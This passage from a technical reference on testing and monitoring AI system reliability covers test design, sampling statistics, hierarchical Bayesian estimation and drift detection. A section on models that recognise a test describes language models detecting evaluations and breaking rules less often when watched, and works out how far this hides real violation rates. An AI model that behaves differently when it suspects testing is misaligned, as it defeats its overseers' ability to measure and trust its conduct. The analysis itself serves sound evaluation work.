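Each approach finds things that the other misses. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather. If the data contain only warm days, analysing them won't suggest that temperature is a problem, but asking where the system will be used in winter will. The report also warns that dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can change the data. A designer working from the mission plan could easily forget the software update, but comparing images from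 before and after it might show a sudden difference.

Principal component analysis, a classical tool for examining data, shows why this division arises. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, so it can't find a factor that never varied in the data, however important that factor will be in use. It will also highlight a factor that varied a great deal, even if that factor makes no difference to success.

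For systems that people talk to, the 2025 report suggests "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which participants think they are using a machine but a hidden person is operating it. Before building the system, designers can then see what users ask for and what they misunderstand. The report also recommends repeating the process, because people will ask an early version for things they never asked the hidden operator for.

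The result may be a list of 50 candidate factors, which is too many to test. The designer can shorten it using the weighted sum from the start of this reference. If a factor splits use into two groups, a change in the mix alters overall success by the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the two success rates. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds 99% of the time on carpet and 98% on tiles, and no building's share of tiles is likely to differ from the test site's by more than 20 percentage points. A different mix of flooring can then change overall success by at most 0.2 percentage points. The designer can drop flooring from the list unless failures on tiles are more dangerous or tiles make some other factor worse.

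### Covering the combinations

A short list can still produce too many combinations. Suppose a tester chooses five factors for a robotaxi, with four levels each:

- **Road speed**: very slow, slow, medium, fast
- **Water**: dry, wet, puddles, flooded
- **Light**: day, dusk, lit night, unlit night
- **Traffic**: empty, light, busy, jammed
- **Pedestrians**: none, few, many, a crowd

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 tests are enough to include every pair of levels from any two factors. Each cell in the table below is one test. Its row gives the road speed, its column gives the water, and its three digits give the levels of light, traffic and pedestrians, numbered in the order above.

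| | Dry | Wet | Puddles | Flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Slow | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| Medium | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Fast | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

The grid has a cell for each pair of road speed and kind of water, so the tests combine every speed with every kind of water. In each position, each digit appears once in every row and every column, so every level of light, for example, is also combined with every speed and every kind of water. For any two positions, each pair of digits also appears exactly once. There are 10 ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of levels for each, or 160 pairs in total. Each test covers 10 of them, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests.

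The fault behind Waymo's recall involved the combination of standing water and a higher-speed road. These 16 tests include that combination once, in the bottom right cell, in daylight with busy traffic and few pedestrians. A tester who had listed flooding as one of the water conditions would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

A fault that needs three conditions together is much easier to miss. If a car enters floods only on fast roads at night, the daylight test in that cell will pass. There are 640 ways to combine three levels from three different factors, and the 16 tests cover 160 of them, or a quarter. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 tests, which is still far fewer than 1,024 and may be worth the effort when failures are dangerous.

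Other faults escape however many combinations the tester covers:

- A fault may depend on a factor that isn't on the list, such as a road that has flooded since the map was made.
- It may depend on the order of events, such as rain that starts after the car has joined a freeway.
- It may occur only some of the time. If a system fails in 30% of attempts at a combination, a single test of that combination will miss the fault 70% of the time.

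Some combinations of conditions may be impossible to stage, such as a flooded road in a traffic jam with a crowd of pedestrians. If the tester deletes a test for this reason, the test set loses all ten pairs of conditions which that test covered. Each pair may still be possible without the other conditions, so the tester has to cover those pairs in other tests.

The pass rate on such a set also doesn't measure reliability, because the table gives every level equal weight. Floods appear in a quarter of these tests, so a car that fails all four flooded tests and passes the rest scores 75%. If one trip in 10,000 involves a flood and the car never fails otherwise, it succeeds on 99.99% of trips. Musa's sampling from the operational profile can be used to estimate how often the faults found by combination tests will matter in use.

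### Language models and agents

It is unclear whether anyone can write an operational design domain (ODD) for a language model, because the input is text and two messages that look alike can place very different demands on the model. ISO describes the ODD of a Level 5 car, which can drive everywhere, as unlimited. A general-purpose chatbot similarly has no stated boundary to test against.

A single deployment is easier to describe. Suppose a housing association wants an agent to deal with repair requests. Its description might look like this:

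| Factor | Permitted | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Tenants with an account | 70% by phone app, 30% by website |
| Task types | Report a repair, change an appointment, ask about progress | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| Language | English, Polish | 85%, 15% |
| Tools | Repairs database, appointment calendar | Calendar unavailable 0.5% of the time |
| Permissions | Book visits costing up to £200; never cancel a gas safety check | 5% of repairs need a person's approval |
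| Network access | The association's own systems only | Constant |
| Period | January to June 2027, with a named model version | Twice as many heating repairs before April |

This description makes several tests obvious, such as having a Polish speaker change an appointment while the calendar is down. It also makes the agent safer than a general-purpose one. Waymo can't control the weather, but the housing association can withhold tools and permissions from its agent. If the booking software rejects any visit over £200, the agent can't book one, whatever it tries.

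Limits on content are harder to enforce because somebody has to judge what a message is about, whereas a car maker can measure rainfall. A tenant might write that the boiler has broken and ask whether they can stop paying rent until it works. The message includes a permitted repair request and a legal question that the association never meant the agent to answer. Any rule for separating the two will misclassify some requests, so the boundary isn't objective in the way ISO requires.

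Even the enforceable limits need checking. In 2026, some test environments that developers had assumed to be isolated turned out not to be.

#### Factors that nobody listed

The main objection to such a description is that it may omit important factors. Before Laban and colleagues ran their experiments, a tester could reasonably have listed programming language and length of instruction, but not whether the user gave the instruction all at once. That turned out to matter a great deal. Other factors would also have been easy to miss. The Epic sepsis model depended on when doctors ordered antibiotics, and Anthropic's routing fault depended on which server handled a request.

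Agents make an environment harder to describe because they change it as they work. For example, an agent may save a badly named file and later be confused by it. The 2025 National Academies report describes anticipating how novelty will enter an open world as a key challenge. It also lists as an open question whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a model's training data.

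Statistics offers a partial answer for requests. Suppose the housing association sorts 1,000 past messages into kinds, and 30 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next message is of a kind not yet seen is about

(number of kinds seen once) / (number of messages) = 30/1,000 = 3%.

If 30 of 1,000 messages are each the only one of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate is that 3% of new messages will be of kinds not yet seen. This is because, if we compared each message with the other 999, 30 of the 1,000 would be of a kind missing from the rest. If the agent succeeds on 96% of messages of the kinds already seen, its overall success rate should be between 93.1%, if it fails on all the unseen kinds, and 96.1%, if it succeeds on all of them.

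The estimate assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as past ones, and it depends on how finely the staff sort the messages into task types. It also leaves out conditions that the messages don't record, such as a server fault. A low figure means that the list of task types is nearly complete, but the description of the environment may still be missing such conditions.

A description is still useful, even though the objection is correct. Car makers face the same difficulty, and ISO's answer is to write down what is known and plan for the rest. For an agent, the equivalent of pulling onto the shoulder is to stop, undo any half-finished change and pass the case to a person. The housing association could also keep an "other" row in its table and move cases out of it as staff work out what they have in common. A developer selling a general-purpose model has no such table and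 can only publish results for many kinds of use, which each buyer must then weight by their own mix of cases.

### Usage studies as partial profiles

Published studies of chatbot use can supply some of those weights. OpenAI's September 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming accounted for about 4% of messages. The average score on a benchmark with a third of its questions about code is therefore a poor guide to performance on what ordinary ChatGPT users were asking for.

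The study is a poor guide to most workplaces, though, because it covered consumer accounts, and an average over hundreds of millions of people may not describe any one organisation. A team's mix of tasks can greatly affect its overall success rate. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for its own researchers' requests about monitoring training runs and 25% for those about infrastructure code. At those rates, a team whose requests are 70% monitoring and 30% infrastructure code would expect about 63% success, and a team with the opposite mix about 41%.

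A buyer can start from a published study and correct it with its own records. One simple method treats the study as if it were a fixed number of local requests. Suppose an engineering firm decides that the 4% figure is worth 100 requests, and that 60 of its own first 300 requests concern programming. Its estimate is then

(100 × 4% + 60) / (100 + 300) = 16%.

As more local requests arrive, the study matters less. The choice of 100 is a judgement about how similar the firm's staff are to the people in the study.

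Before release, there may be no local records, so the buyer can work with a range of profiles instead of a single one, as the 2025 National Academies report proposes for safety-critical benchmarks. Suppose the housing association's agent succeeds on 90% of appointment changes and 98% of everything else. If appointment changes could be anywhere from 10% to 40% of requests, overall success is between 94.8% and 97.2%. An association that needs 94% can go ahead without knowing the exact mix, but one that needs 96% has to find out more about what its tenants will request first.

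Usage studies also tend to classify requests by topic, which is only one of the factors that affect success. "Writing" covers both a birthday message and a grant application. A topic count doesn't show how long the tasks are, how many messages people take to explain them or whether the answer matters. A buyer may learn more from a hundred real requests from the people who will use the system, with notes on what each person was trying to do, than from a million requests classified by topic.

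## Estimating reliability before release

A tester who has an operational profile can draw cases from it, run the system on each one and count the failures. The number of cases needed depends mostly on how rare the failures have to be.

### How many trials

Suppose a system fails on a proportion f of tasks drawn independently from the profile. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. If all n trials are clean, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have made this result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest failure rate still in play solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

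f ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A hundred clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one of the trials fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700, and if two fail, to about 6,300.

Good systems often miss this standard. A system that fails on 0.05% of tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Repeated attempts also make it easier for a bad system to pass. A system that fails on 0.1% of tasks has a 5% chance of passing, but if its developer makes ten versions with that same failure rate and tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested before one passed.

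Making a separate reliability claim for each subgroup multiplies the number of trials needed. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% in each of 20 subgroups takes about 3,000 trials without a failure per subgroup, or 60,000 in total. Each claim then still has a 5% risk of being wrong, and being 95% confident in all 20 at once takes about 6,000 trials per subgroup, or 120,000 in total. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical method from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. At $200 a task, 60,000 trials would cost $12 million.

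Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. A large commercial service can cover that distance much faster. Waymo's half a million trips a week would do it in about two years if the average trip were five miles. But by then the service has long been open to the public, and the company has probably changed the software many times.

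### Repeated runs and new tasks

Running each task several times is cheaper than writing new tasks, but the extra runs are worth less. If a tester runs M tasks K times each, the standard error of the average success rate is

√[(V + W/K) / M],

where V is the variance of the success rate between tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. Take an agent that always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the other half. Ten runs of 100 tasks look like 1,000 trials, which would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The true figure is 5 points, the same as for a single run of each task.

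*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the grouping of runs within tasks gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they weren't. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the same grouping to allocate the test budget, with separate decisions about when to stop repeating one item and when to stop testing the whole set. Repeats are most useful for measuring an agent's consistency. To estimate its average success rate, it is usually better to add new tasks.

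### Sampling by subgroup

Sampling in proportion to the profile, as Musa proposed, leaves few cases in rare subgroups. The alternative is to choose the number of cases in each subgroup and then weight the results by the profile. The estimate is the weighted sum from the start of this reference, and its standard error is

√[Σ w_k² p_k (1 − p_k) / n_k],

where n_k is the number of cases from subgroup k.

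The system discussed earlier succeeds on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for two ways a tester limited to 1,000 cases could divide them between the two kinds.

| Where the hospital will use the system | 900 routine, 100 unusual | 500 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, 10% unusual | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Referral centre, 50% unusual | ±4.9 | ±2.3 |

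The first split matches the clinic's profile and gives a slightly better estimate there, but the even split gives a far better one for the referral centre. Reweighting the first sample to match the referral centre gives each unusual case nine times the weight of each routine one, so the 1,000 cases provide only about as much precision as 360 drawn from the centre's own profile. A developer who doesn't know where customers will use a system should lean towards even sampling.

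Reweighting does not work when the test included no cases from a subgroup, because there is no result to weight. Suppose 5% of the referral centre's patients are children and the test covered only adults. If the success rate for adults is 77.5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 73.6%, if the system fails on every child, to 78.6%, if it succeeds on all of them. A larger sample of adults would not narrow that range. A forecast from the demands of the task might suggest where in the range the overall rate lies, but only tests on children can confirm it.

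### Thousands of small cells

How small can the subgroups be? Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, took the idea close to its limit. They divided all the possible inputs to an image classifier or similar model into tiny cells and estimated the overall failure rate as

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell.

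In their main example, each input is a point on a square with sides of length 1, and the model has to say which of two classes it belongs to. The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between any two data points with different correct labels, and make the cells slightly smaller, so that each cell should have only one correct answer. Here the distance was 0.004013 and the cells were 0.004 wide, which made 62,500 cells.
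2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by spreading every observed point into a small hill of probability and adding up the hills.
3. Find each cell's correct label from the labelled points inside it. If they disagree, count the whole cell as a failure. If the cell is empty, run the model on random points in it and treat its most common answer as correct.
4. Run the model on random points in each cell and count the disagreements with the cell's label.

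This approach is attractive because it allows many tests from a few labelled examples. Once a person has labelled one point, a computer can test the model on any number of nearby points. Ordinary testing would need a new label for each.

| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Failure rate from the cell method |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
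| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.44% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to robustness. The models for the artificial points rarely change their answer after a small change in the input, while the image models often do. They may be right, but the method assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile. If they are, the ordinary test error already estimates the same failure rate, so the tenfold gap on the sparse data needs another explanation. Step 3 is a likely cause. If a model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats its wrong answer as correct and counts the cell as perfect. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the larger gap.

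The published upper bounds are also doubtful. For the main example, the paper reports an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would put the bound at about 0.88%. The printed bound matches adding 1.96 times the variance instead. Either the variance column contains standard deviations or the bounds are much too low.

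The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten gives 100 cells for two dimensions and 10¹⁶ for 16. For the photographs, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 most probable cells, which took 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours. They suggest testing cells that cover 99% of use and, to be cautious, assuming that the model fails on the remaining 1%. That assumption adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, so the result could not support a claim that the rate is 0.1%.

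A cell method for language models would face another obstacle, because a small change to a text can change the right answer. Adding "don't" to "cancel my booking" reverses it, whereas two photographs that differ by a few pixels nearly always show the same thing.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) connects a later version of the method to the safety of a whole vehicle. The researchers start from a tolerable accident rate and work back through the chains of faults that could cause an accident to find how low the classifier's failure rate must be. They tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Starting from the tolerable accident rate seems right for any of the methods here, since a limit of 0.1% may be far stricter than one use requires and far too lax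 for another.

### Sharing information between subgroups

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to let related subgroups inform one another. An agent that handles repair requests well in English will probably do fairly well in Polish, so a tester with ten Polish results needn't treat them in isolation. A simple version of the calculation estimates a subgroup's success rate as

(C + μν) / (N + ν),

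where C is the number of successes in N trials, μ is the average success rate across related subgroups and ν is how many trials that average is worth. Suppose the housing association's agent succeeds in 7 of 10 Polish tests and 368 of 400 English ones, and that μ is 90% and ν is 20. The estimate for Polish rises from 70% to 83%, while the estimate for English stays at 92%. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Small subgroups borrow heavily from the others and large ones barely move.

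A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates μ and ν from the data instead of having the tester choose them. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about μ and ν before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. The more similar the subgroups turn out to be, the larger ν is and the more each subgroup's estimate draws on results from the others.

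Partial pooling improves estimates on average, but it can hide poor performance in the subgroup that most needs attention. If the agent's true success rate in Polish is 70%, the pooled estimate of 83% is 13 points too high. A pooled estimate well above a subgroup's own results is a reason to collect more cases from that subgroup, especially when failures there would be serious.

#### HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES for evaluations with several layers, in which runs are grouped by question, questions by subject, and results by model. It converts each success probability p to its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and treats this as a sum of effects, such as those of the model, the subject and the amount of reasoning. The effects within each layer share information as just described. The method is meant to remain usable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where conventional tests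 become unreliable.

The output is a probability distribution for each success rate, which helps when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a developer plans to add extra safeguards if a model solves more than 25% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that scores 24.9% is not meaningfully safer than one that scores 25.1%. With a distribution, the developer can calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% and add the safeguards if that probability is too high.

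In the four-way comparison of uncertainty methods, the kind of model that HiBayES uses gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups of results, the best-known alternative that accounts for grouping. This is encouraging for expensive agent tests, but stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Some of the stability comes automatically from partial pooling, which pulls estimates from small samples towards the average.

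#### HIP-LLM

HiBayES doesn't include an operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add one in HIP-LLM, the method behind the benchmark scores in the first section. It has three layers, the lowest of which contains four benchmarks, two on programming and two on reading. The two benchmarks in each subject share a μ and a ν, but the subjects are independent, so a model's programming results don't affect its reading estimates. HIP-LLM then weights the benchmarks by the profile to get a success rate for each subject, and weights the subjects to get one for the whole model.

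The method also forecasts R(n), the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, and carries the uncertainty about the success rate into that forecast. The effect can be large. Suppose a tester considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely at first and then sees N clean trials. The chance that the next n are also clean is

(N + 1) / (N + n + 1).

After 100 clean trials, the chance of another 100 is only about 50%. After 3,000, it is 97%.

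The first of those answers depends heavily on the tester's starting belief, or prior. If the tester counts experience with a similar system as another 99 clean trials, the answer rises from 50% to 67%. Testers may reasonably disagree about whether to count that experience, so HIP-LLM runs the calculation with a set of priors. It reports the range of results, and a cautious buyer can use the lower end.

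The set must be chosen carefully. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. The expected rate is written as a/(a + b), with a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. These ranges also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives 67%. The set therefore includes a more pessimistic expectation than the assessor holds, and the assessor might not notice.

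When the profile changes so that multiple-choice questions make up 90% of the reading tasks instead of 10%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's expected success, estimated from the benchmark scores, falls only from 89% to 85%, while GPT-4o's falls from 87% to 59%. On these figures, Sonnet is the safer choice for a buyer who is unsure of the mix, even if the two models look equal on the mix the buyer expects.

GPT-4o's drop depends entirely on its odd score of 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions, which other results in the same paper contradict. With the paper's baseline weights, the benchmark scores imply that GPT-4o succeeds on about 68% of all tasks, the lowest of the four models tested. But in the paper's forecasts of R(n), every model is between 80% and 87% for a single task, and GPT-4o ranks second. The calculation correctly shows how an uneven model would behave, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o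 was uneven.

#### How much the extra machinery helps

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES on simulated data with a true overall success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 trials and the correct profile, HiBayES estimated 57.5%, and a basic model that shared no information between subgroups came slightly closer, at 57.8%. HIP-LLM gave a range of 57.4% to 58.2%. Sharing information evidently adds little when every subgroup has at least 100 results.

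The results of their second simulation, which used ten times as much data, contain an error. With the correct profile, the table gives HIP-LLM's median estimates as 57.8% to 58.0%, but its 90% interval as 58.3% to 60.2%. A median can't lie outside that interval, so these results don't show which method is better.

HIP-LLM assumes fresh sessions and independent tasks. To check how much this matters, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked about 300 reading questions in one continuous conversation. They recalculated their results with success rates of 91.5%, 94.0% and 94.5% on those questions, and found only modest changes. This tests whether the results change if memory alters the average success rate, but not if failures come in runs, as they might when an agent saves a wrong address and uses it for the rest of the day.

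The profile remains the weakest part in practice, because the weights in these experiments are only stand-ins based on benchmark sizes. Better statistics can't compensate for a wrong profile, so a buyer with a limited budget should probably improve the profile before replacing a basic model with a hierarchical one.

### Alternatives to the average

When the mix of requests is uncertain, a tester can also report how bad performance could get. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are unusual, and two agents each fail on 5% of requests overall. Agent A fails on 4% of routine requests and 14% of unusual ones, while Agent B fails on 1% of routine requests and 41% of unusual ones.

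| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate in the worst subgroup | 14% | 41% |
| Failure rate if unusual requests double to 20% | 6% | 9% |
| Share of unusual requests at which failures reach 10% | 60% | 22.5% |

Performance on the worst subgroup is the simplest of these measures, and the right one when every group of users is entitled to a working system. But it doesn't account for how common that group is, and when there are many small subgroups, the worst result may be due to chance. If an agent fails on 5% of requests in each of 20 subgroups, and the tester runs 20 cases per subgroup, the highest observed failure rate will typically be 15% or 20%.

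The third row of the table gives the worst result within a stated range of profiles. Someone has to choose that range, and it is often hard to justify allowing a doubling rather than a tripling.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem round. The user states the worst performance they can accept, and the method finds the smallest change in the profile that would cause it. People usually find it easier to say what failure rate they can tolerate than how much the world might change. They define stability as

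I_y = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average loss under Q is at least y,

where P is the present profile, Q is a possible future one and y is the limit. The loss can be a failure rate or a cost. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)].

For agent B, the unusual share has to rise from 10% to 22.5%, so

I = 0.225 ln(0.225/0.1) + 0.775 ln(0.775/0.9) ≈ 0.07.

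For agent A, the share has to reach 60%, and the result is about 0.75. By this measure A is eleven times as stable, although the averages are identical.

If the profile stays the same, the chance that m requests drawn from it will contain such a bad mix is at most e^(−mI). For agent B and 100 requests, this bound is about 0.13%, so a week with such a mix would suggest that the profile had changed.

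With more than two subgroups, many changes in the profile would reach the limit. The smallest change multiplies the frequency of each kind of case by e^(λR), where R is the loss on that kind and λ is just large enough to raise the average loss to y. The kinds with the highest loss therefore increase by the largest factor. A computer only has to search for λ, however many kinds of case there are.

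The loss has to be the expected loss for each kind of case, such as the 41% for unusual requests. If a tester uses raw passes and failures instead, the method can make failures more common within every subgroup. Both agents then get a stability of about 0.02 because they fail equally often overall, and the comparison is useless. The tester therefore still needs the description of the environment to identify which factors might change.

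Namkoong and colleagues illustrate the need for the measure with two models trained on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. The researchers report that the designs their measure rated most stable continued to perform well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

Estimating stability against an extreme loss takes much more data, because the answer depends on rare cases. If losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, halving the error in the estimate takes about 4 times as much data when the limit is 2, and about 16 times as much when it is 4. The paper proves that no estimation method can avoid this. Stability also doesn't account for any condition that never occurs in the data, because D is then infinite. An agent that fails on every request in Welsh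 can look perfectly stable if the test data contained no Welsh requests.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is safe for a sepsis model but less so for a language model, which may be able to tell when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Models and people both found tests easier to identify when they involved agents. Later models may well be better at this.

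Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently because of it. But if it does, testing can greatly underestimate how often the model breaks rules in use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and never breaks the rule when it does. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true one. If they ran 3,000 trials and saw no violations, only about 600 of those trials would have gone unrecognised, so the upper bound on the real rate should be 0.5% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognised every test, running more trials would not reveal any violations.

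Whether a model identifies a task as a test probably matters more when the model can follow a rule but sometimes doesn't, because it could follow the rule more often during the test. If the model can't do the task at all, such as reading a badly scanned invoice, it will fail either way.

One remedy is to build tests from real usage. With users' permission, a developer can take past conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. The test includes real typing errors, half-explained problems and changes of subject, which are hard to invent. This also brings the test closer to the operational profile, so it is worth doing even for a model that never detects tests.

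When a developer tests a new model by replaying conversations, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a user might have reacted differently to the new one. The test covers only the next reply, because no user is there to answer it. For an agent, the developer has to simulate the databases and other tools, and the model may detect the simulation. The results are also only as representative as the users who agreed to share their conversations.

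### The search for guarantees

Sampling can give a limited guarantee. If 3,000 independent cases are drawn from the operational profile and none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, however the system works. The bound does not apply to a different profile or to a kind of case that nobody sampled. Predicting reliability there would require a theory of when a system's success on some tasks carries over to others.

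*Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is based on the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do and explain when and why an ability will or won't appear. DARPA argues that current tests treat AI systems like people taking a quiz, although there is no reason to assume a system would give the same answer if the question were simply reworded. The agency is working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

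Progress is hard to judge so far. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Shafto describes the evaluation of AI models as almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". According to the abstract, the talk reviews the programme's first year and promising directions, but the abstract mentions no guarantee that the programme has achieved.

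Shafto is right about guarantees but goes too far on prediction. Reweighted test results predict performance in use when the success rate in each subgroup stays the same, and trends across models often predict accuracy in a new setting. But it is hard to know in advance when those conditions hold. The best-known theoretical bound on error in a new setting doesn't solve this, because one of its terms can't be measured without correct answers from that setting. A useful theory would have to replace that term with something a tester can check before release.

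## Checking reliability after release

Tests before release can't cover conditions that nobody anticipated, so operators also need to check a system while people are using it. This is difficult mainly because they often don't know which of its answers were right. A lender waits years to find out who defaults, and a chatbot's users rarely report whether its advice worked. Sometimes operators learn the correct answers for only some cases, and those cases aren't a random selection.

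Suppose an insurer's model processes 10,000 travel claims a month. It pays 9,000 automatically and sends 1,000 to staff, who find that the model should have paid 200 of them. Nobody checks the 9,000 paid claims, so the insurer doesn't learn how many the model should have refused. Customers may complain if they are paid too little, but probably not if they are paid too much.

The insurer could watch for changes in the claims, estimate the model's accuracy from its confidence, or have staff check a random sample of payments. The first two methods take little work because they don't need new correct answers, but both depend on assumptions that the insurer can't verify without such answers.

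### Alarms on changed inputs

A drift alarm compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the original test data, and warns the operator if the difference is larger than chance would explain. An operator who uses it to check performance is assuming that errors rise when, and only when, the inputs change.

That assumption can fail in both directions. A drift alarm would miss the rent model's failure in London, and it would go off for harmless changes, as in the simulation by Singh and colleagues. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) illustrate a harmless shift with two groups of cases that barely overlap. One group falls from 70% of cases to 30%, which any reasonable drift alarm would detect. But a model whose decision boundary is halfway between the groups is wrong about 2.3% of the time in each, so its overall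 error rate stays at about 2.3%. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether performance has fallen by more than a stated tolerance, whatever kind of shift caused the fall.

An operator also needs to distinguish a single unfamiliar input from a changed population. Suppose 1 claim in 1,000 is of a kind the model has never seen, and a detector flags 90% of those claims and 1% of ordinary ones. If the insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, the detector will flag about 109, of which only 9 are unfamiliar, so one flag is weak evidence that a claim is unfamiliar. But if the number of flags jumps to 190 in a month, the mix of claims has almost certainly changed, because chance rarely moves that number by more than about 20. A population can also change without any unfamiliar inputs. If the insurer starts selling to skiers, it will receive many more claims for broken legs, each much like the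 ones it already handled.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also miss inputs that a model gets wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model built to detect road signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training images. A detector that looks for inputs unlike the training images could catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it would probably miss the sign the model failed to learn.

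Alerts are even harder to interpret with agents, because the agent may be adapting successfully to something new. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* therefore proposes a second layer of monitoring that shows a human operator what is happening inside the agent, so they can decide whether to step in. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. It would also need an operator who can understand this information quickly enough to act.

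### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most models give each answer a confidence score. The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average these scores, so an average confidence of 85% gives an estimated accuracy of 85%. This works only if the model is calibrated on the new cases, and a model calibrated on old data often isn't.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a different method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose the insurer's model got 80 of 1,000 claims wrong in an earlier test. The insurer finds the confidence level that 80 of those 1,000 claims fell below, say 0.7. If 150 of the next 1,000 claims fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 15%. The method assumes only that the share of claims below the threshold will keep matching the error rate, even if the claims below it aren't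 the ones the model gets wrong.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on images and text for which they knew the correct answers. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate from how often two copies of a model, trained with different random choices, give different answers.

| Type of shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
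|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

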